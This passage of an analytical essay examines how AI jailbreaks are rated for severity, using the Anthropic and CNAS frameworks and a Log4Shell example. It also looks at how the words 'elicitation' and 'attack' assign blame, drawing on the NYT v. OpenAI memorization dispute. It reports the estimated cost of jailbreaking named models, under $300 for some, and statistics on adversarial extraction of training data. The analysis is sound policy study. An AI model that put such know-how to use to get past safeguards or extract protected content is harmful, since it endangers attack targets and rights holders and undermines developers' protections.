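Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical cases, a jailbreak gets a model to identify the flaw either in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it, or today, when every scanner detects it.

One such jailbreak can show how the draft's rules apply, assuming it works on the first try, reveals only this flaw, and is known only to a trusted researcher who keeps it confidential.

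| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, up to the maximum of 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0, because it works on only one flaw | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | High, if little work remains to turn the answer into an attack | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0, because a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | Not needed |
| Level | Depends on the sum, and reviewers may raise it | CJS-0 |

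The model gives the same answer on both dates. In 2021, the sum might understate the danger because two of the axes score 0, but reviewers could raise the level, since the jailbreak had revealed a new, critical flaw in software used around the world. Today, an attacker would learn nothing from the answer that a free scanner wouldn't reveal. By SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires.

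This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But when several companies release models with similar abilities, each company's jailbreaks score lower because the other models are available, even though attackers as a group can do more than before. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the same weakness when they compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models.

Reviewers also have to decide what "available" means. In July, the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If reviewers count a jailbroken Grok's capabilities as already available,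 they will rate jailbreaks of better-protected models as less severe because Grok's safeguards are weak. Leaving Grok out would overstate how much a Fable 5 jailbreak adds to what an attacker with $300 can already do.

### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published a proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. Both have four axes, but the axes don't match one for one.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
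|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth, although CJS covers only cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task with tools | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, including whether it is otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
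| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition. AISI's work on Fable 5 increased in depth from answers to single questions to several steps of a task, but had not reached complete long tasks. On the CJS scale, this progress would appear only indirectly, as greater capability gain or less work for the attacker. However, the scale is better at separating skill in hacking from skill in prompting, which matters when a jailbreak is easy to use but helps only people who already know how to attack a network.

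The proposals differ more over who should do the scoring. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. For Fable 5, Anthropic published such a comparison only after the models were offline. If a government team had made the comparison before 12 June, it would have known whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and Anthropic could not have dismissed the result as a misunderstanding, as it did with the order.

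CNAS also links the score to a range of responses, from patching a single jailbreak to cutting off public access. One intermediate option is to limit access to people whose identity the developer has verified.

### Whether a severity score makes identity irrelevant

Both proposals rate a jailbreak mainly by its effects. A technique would have the same capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization whether Amazon, AISI or a criminal found it. The scorer wouldn't need to know whether Amazon had permission to test Fable 5, why Jassy mentioned the result, or how Moussouris votes. In June, people argued about some of these things when they could have been testing the technique on harder code.

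The score still depends partly on identity because of its discoverability axis. A technique scores 0 on this axis if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Once it is public, it gets the full score. Somebody has to decide which reporters to trust, and an independent hacker may find it harder to qualify than a government institute. This use of identity is defensible because attackers can't use a technique they can't obtain, but it makes the score depend on who has the technique as well as what it does.

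Scoring capability gain also requires an assumption about who the attacker is. An answer that greatly helps an amateur may add nothing for a professional, and in the draft the top score is only for help that is at an expert's level or speeds up experts. Two reviewers who assume different attackers could therefore score the same answer differently even if they agree on the facts.

The severity scale doesn't address the larger question of who may use a dangerous ability. Anthropic holds that authorization separates legitimate high-risk security work from harmful work, and it blocks all high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows to be acting properly. Suppose that a security firm has a hospital's consent to test its network, and an employee of the firm jailbreaks Fable 5 to write an exploit that no public tool could produce. A criminal uses the same jailbreak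 to attack the same hospital. The jailbreak has the same severity level in both cases. Anthropic can use that level to decide how urgently to block the jailbreak, but not to determine which attack the hospital agreed to.

If the firm belonged to Project Glasswing, its employee could ask Mythos 5 for the exploit and would need no jailbreak at all.

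## How the choice of word assigns responsibility

A severity score can help a developer decide how urgently to block a jailbreak, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for the harm. People often assign that responsibility through their choice of verb, without arguing for it. If they say a tester "elicited" weapons instructions from a model, they present the model as the danger, whereas if they say someone "attacked" the model and got the same instructions, they present that person as the danger.

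Written out as an argument, the worry has five premises:

1. To say that someone elicited an answer is to say that the hazard was already in the model.
2. The developer must answer for any hazard in its model.
3. To say that someone attacked the model is to say that an intruder caused the harm.
4. An intruder must answer for that harm, and the owner of the system need not.
5. Both words can describe the same transcript.

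If all five premises are true, a writer can move responsibility from the company to the user by changing one word. The four identical transcripts of the biology question support the fifth premise. The others are less certain, as a long-running copyright lawsuit shows.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train language models. Exhibit J to its complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4 producing several paragraphs of Times articles. In February 2024, OpenAI (2024) asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, this person made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, used "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use, and had to give the model portions of the articles it reproduced.

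Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. The newspaper gave its full answer in March in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which calls the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". The Times said it had "elicited examples of memorization" by giving GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that it had to do this because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

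The Times and OpenAI agreed on the basic method, which was to give the model the start of an article and see whether it continued the text. OpenAI also used the Times's verb, saying that the newspaper had "sought to elicit verbatim passages of" the articles.

The two sides disagreed about what the examples proved, and OpenAI had a fair point about the effort needed to produce them. Exhibit J showed only successes, so nobody could tell from it how many attempts they took. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, each of the 100 examples took 300 attempts on average.

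How much the number of attempts matters depends on what the Times was trying to prove. One long verbatim passage is strong evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the articles, however many attempts it took. The model might have learned the passage from another website, though, since OpenAI says that virtually all of the articles appear on several. The number of attempts matters a great deal to whether ChatGPT could replace a Times subscription, because few readers would make 300 attempts to get an article when they must already have part of it. OpenAI could have made this point by citing the number of attempts, without calling anyone a hacker.

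### Whether the hazard was in the model

The first premise is well supported in this case. Suppose a tester supplies the first 50 words of an article and the model reproduces the next 300 exactly. The prompt contained none of those 300 words, so the model must have supplied them. As a check, the tester could repeat the test with an article published after the model's training ended. If the model continues that opening fluently but in different words from the real article, an opening alone was not enough to produce a match. OpenAI also placed the fault in its own product when it called the problem a "bug".

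"Elicited" suggests that one model had the ability all along. That may not be true when an open model learns to do something harmful from a stronger model's harmless answers, or when a user combines several acceptable answers into something harmful.

The second premise is too strong. A kitchen knife is dangerous because it is sharp, but its maker isn't normally responsible for a stabbing. A developer's responsibility should also depend on what it knew, what it could reasonably have prevented, and how easily an ordinary user could cause the harm. A company that released a model after finding that one plain question produced weapons instructions would bear much more responsibility than one whose model produced them only after months of expert work.

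### The faulty lock and the burglar

The fourth premise assumes that if the intruder is responsible, the owner is not. Suppose a landlord knows that the lock on a flat's door is faulty, and a burglar enters through that door. The burglar is fully responsible for the theft, but the landlord is still responsible for not repairing the lock. Calling the event a burglary is accurate and does not excuse the landlord.

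This reply refutes the argument as a claim about who is responsible. It is less reassuring about whom people will hold responsible, because someone who hears only about the burglar has no reason to ask about the lock.

The Times was more like a neighbour who suspects a lock is faulty, opens the door with a plastic card, takes nothing and tells the tenant. She may have trespassed, but the lock is faulty either way. OpenAI cited terms of use that prohibited infringing other people's rights and extracting data. The ban on extracting data fits better, since the Times could hardly infringe its own copyright. Even if the newspaper broke that rule, that would not change what GPT-4 had memorized.

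Under the copyright doctrine of contributory infringement, a company could also be liable for its users' copying if it knew or had reason to know of it and materially contributed to it. The Times included this claim as a fallback, in case the court decided that users, not OpenAI, infringed when a model reproduced an article.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025), by Judge Sidney Stein, denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim. In deciding whether users had plausibly infringed, Stein counted Exhibit J in the newspaper's favor and did not discuss the hacking accusation. The defendants had relied on an older case in which the legal publisher West alleged that a maker of CD-ROMs was liable for its users' infringement. West could identify only its own lawyer as having used the discs to infringe its copyright, and West lost. OpenAI similarly complained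 that the Times's examples came from someone the Times had paid.

Judge Stein thought the Times had stronger support for its claim because its complaint included over 100 pages of examples and alleged "widely publicized" infringement by other users. He also noted that at least two of the five examples from another plaintiff, the Center for Investigative Reporting, illustrated how easily users could infringe. But a judge must assume at this stage that the facts in a complaint are true, so he did not find that the newspaper's methods were fair or that any user had infringed.

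The complaints also cited reports that people were using the models to "elicit copyrighted content". Judge Stein treated these reports as one reason to think that OpenAI and Microsoft should have known about the problem. The users' actions therefore strengthened the case against the companies, whereas the fourth premise implies that they should have weakened it. Eric Goldman, the blog's host, concluded in comments published with McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* that OpenAI could not escape liability by blaming its users.

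That conclusion has since lost much of its support. In 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Both sides agreed that the decision had "reshaped" the standard for contributory infringement, according to The New York Times' *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The news publishers dropped their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. In August, Judge Stein permanently dismissed those claims, except Ziff Davis's claims about some newer models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News group add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft.

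Who produces an output may therefore matter more than it did in 2024. If a court decided that the user does, the Times could no longer use this claim to hold OpenAI liable as well. The direct claim over training remains, and the main dispute is whether the copying is fair use. The court had not ruled on this by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

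### Attacks without an intruder

OpenAI's later evidence counts against the third premise, that an attack implies an intruder. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own expert used "adversarial" prompts to try to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. The memorandum calls similar work by the publishers' experts "forced" regurgitation.

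| Study | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, real conversations | 20 million ChatGPT logs | 24 verbatim matches |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about the articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | No matches |
| OpenAI's expert, "adversarial" prompts | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of the articles' content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Partial matches for under 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

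The first two studies estimate what happens in ordinary use. They support OpenAI's claim that people rarely get articles this way, although a billion conversations at the same rate would contain about 1,200 matches. The other two estimate how much a determined person could extract, so they are closer to capability elicitation. OpenAI relies on them too, arguing that 4.4% is well below the 16% of a book that experts extracted in an earlier case about Google Books.

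The percentages in the last two rows are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 2.3% seems to be an average over all 19 articles, whereas the publishers' 4.4% covers only the 2.6% of works that yielded something. The publishers' average over all works is about 0.1%, so OpenAI's expert apparently extracted about 20 times as much per article on average.

Effort per article could explain the difference in results. OpenAI calls the publishers' attempts "extreme", but the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, by Rijo's count. If spread over all of them, 250 million prompts would average about 23 per work, while OpenAI's expert used nearly 500 per article. Nineteen articles are a very small sample, and the studies may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that neither result is an upper limit.

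OpenAI's expert was not an intruder, though he used methods that the company associates with attackers. People who probe models for a living or as a hobby also use the language of attack without implying wrongdoing. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners from many backgrounds about what they do, why they do it and which strategies they use. It uses grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what interviewees say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance.

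"Summon a Demon and Bind It" describes red teaming as "attacking" language models, but defines it as limit-seeking and non-malicious. It also describes the work as manual and heavily dependent on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset". If practitioners generally talk this way, "attack" refers to a method and does not imply guilt. A judge or newspaper reader who doesn't know this usage could easily take the word as an accusation.

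The interviews are better evidence about how practitioners see themselves than about everyone who jailbreaks a model. Criminals have little reason to volunteer for an academic interview, so the sample may have made the researchers more likely to find the activity non-malicious. The definition is also partly out of date, because it describes red teaming as manual and OpenAI now uses automated searches for jailbreaks as well.

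### Two vocabularies in one system card

Developers use the language of both evaluation and attack about the same model, often in the same document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the success rate on Firefox exploits as a result about the model, and the time AISI's red team needed to develop a jailbreak as a result about the safeguards. That time also depends on the red team's skill.

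Anthropic treats a refusal as underperformance in a test of a model's weapons capabilities, but the same refusal would be a success in a test of its safeguards.

None of this looks like an attempt to avoid blame, because the developer has to act on either result. A high capability score means the developer needs strong safeguards, and a successful jailbreak means those safeguards need work. The choice of word shifts responsibility more easily when a company is describing someone else's test of its product, particularly if that person is suing the company.

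### Whether to keep two vocabularies

Supporters of keeping separate terms can argue that the terms show who had consent, help people report problems to the right place, and make rules easier to enforce.

The consent argument is weak because AISI calls its authorized work jailbreaking and the Times called its unauthorized work elicitation. When readers need to know whether a tester had permission, writers should say so directly.

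The argument that separate terms help with reporting is better. A developer may be able to fix a jailbreak, and a programme such as Anthropic's for Fable 5 gives the person who found it somewhere to report it. A capability result is more useful to whoever decides whether to release the model and with what protections. If both were reported as "elicitation results", someone would have to sort them again.

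To enforce its rules, a company also needs a word for what users may not do. It could not sensibly ban elicitation, since every user who rewords a question to get a better answer is doing it. A ban on bypassing safeguards is narrower, but it still covers both researchers and criminals.

The main argument against the double vocabulary is that it discourages outside scrutiny. The Times could afford lawyers to answer an accusation of hacking, but a graduate student might drop a project over the same accusation, or never start it for fear of one. The safe-harbor proposals would reduce the legal risk, but a researcher could still lose a job or a grant because the work was called hacking.

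Using separate words can also make it harder to see that the methods are shared. An evaluator who ignores research on attacks may miss a technique that would raise a capability score, and so leave a larger elicitation gap. This problem is probably shrinking, at least among specialists, because some papers now merge the terms.

Outsiders can also borrow the language of software security and say they are "reporting a vulnerability". This makes the developer responsible for fixing the flaw and the researcher responsible for keeping the details private for a while. The phrase suits a jailbreak with a known fix better than it suits the Times, whose complaint was about how OpenAI had built the model. A patch that stopped GPT-4 from reciting articles would have hidden the evidence without undoing the copying.

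On balance, the terms "elicitation" and "jailbreaking" are worth keeping as names for two measurements, the first of what a model can do and the second of how well its safeguards hold. They are a poor way to classify the people who do the prompting.

### Neutral wordings

Some existing phrases avoid choosing between "elicitation" and "attack". To compare them, suppose that a reporter who has no agreement with OpenAI gives GPT-4 the first 50 words of an article 300 times. The model reproduces the article's next 200 words once and writes something else the other 299 times.

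| Wording | Applied to the example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Adversarial elicitation", from Russinovich and colleagues | The reporter obtained 200 words by adversarial elicitation. | "Adversarial" still suggests hostility, and the failed attempts are missing. |
| "Safety bypass", from HackerOne's standard | The reporter found a safety bypass. | It implies that a safeguard was in the way, but the model may just have guessed wrong 299 times. |
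| "In response to specific prompts", from Judge Stein's summary of the complaints | GPT-4 reproduced 200 words in response to a specific prompt. | It sounds as if the prompt works every time. |
| A statement of the test conditions, which *Frontier Lag* recommends for capability claims | Given the first 50 words, GPT-4 reproduced the next 200 in 1 of 300 attempts. | It is long, and it omits permission unless the writer adds it. |

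The statement of conditions is the best of these because both sides could accept it and still argue about what it shows. The Times could cite the 200 words as evidence of copying, and OpenAI could cite the 299 failures as evidence that ordinary readers would not get articles this way. The other wordings would fit in a headline, but they omit the number of attempts, the fact most relevant to how much harm the developer should have expected.

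The writer still has to choose which conditions to include. For "fix this code", a count of attempts would add little, since the request apparently worked without much searching. A fair description would need to mention the earlier refusal and the weaker models that could find the same flaws.
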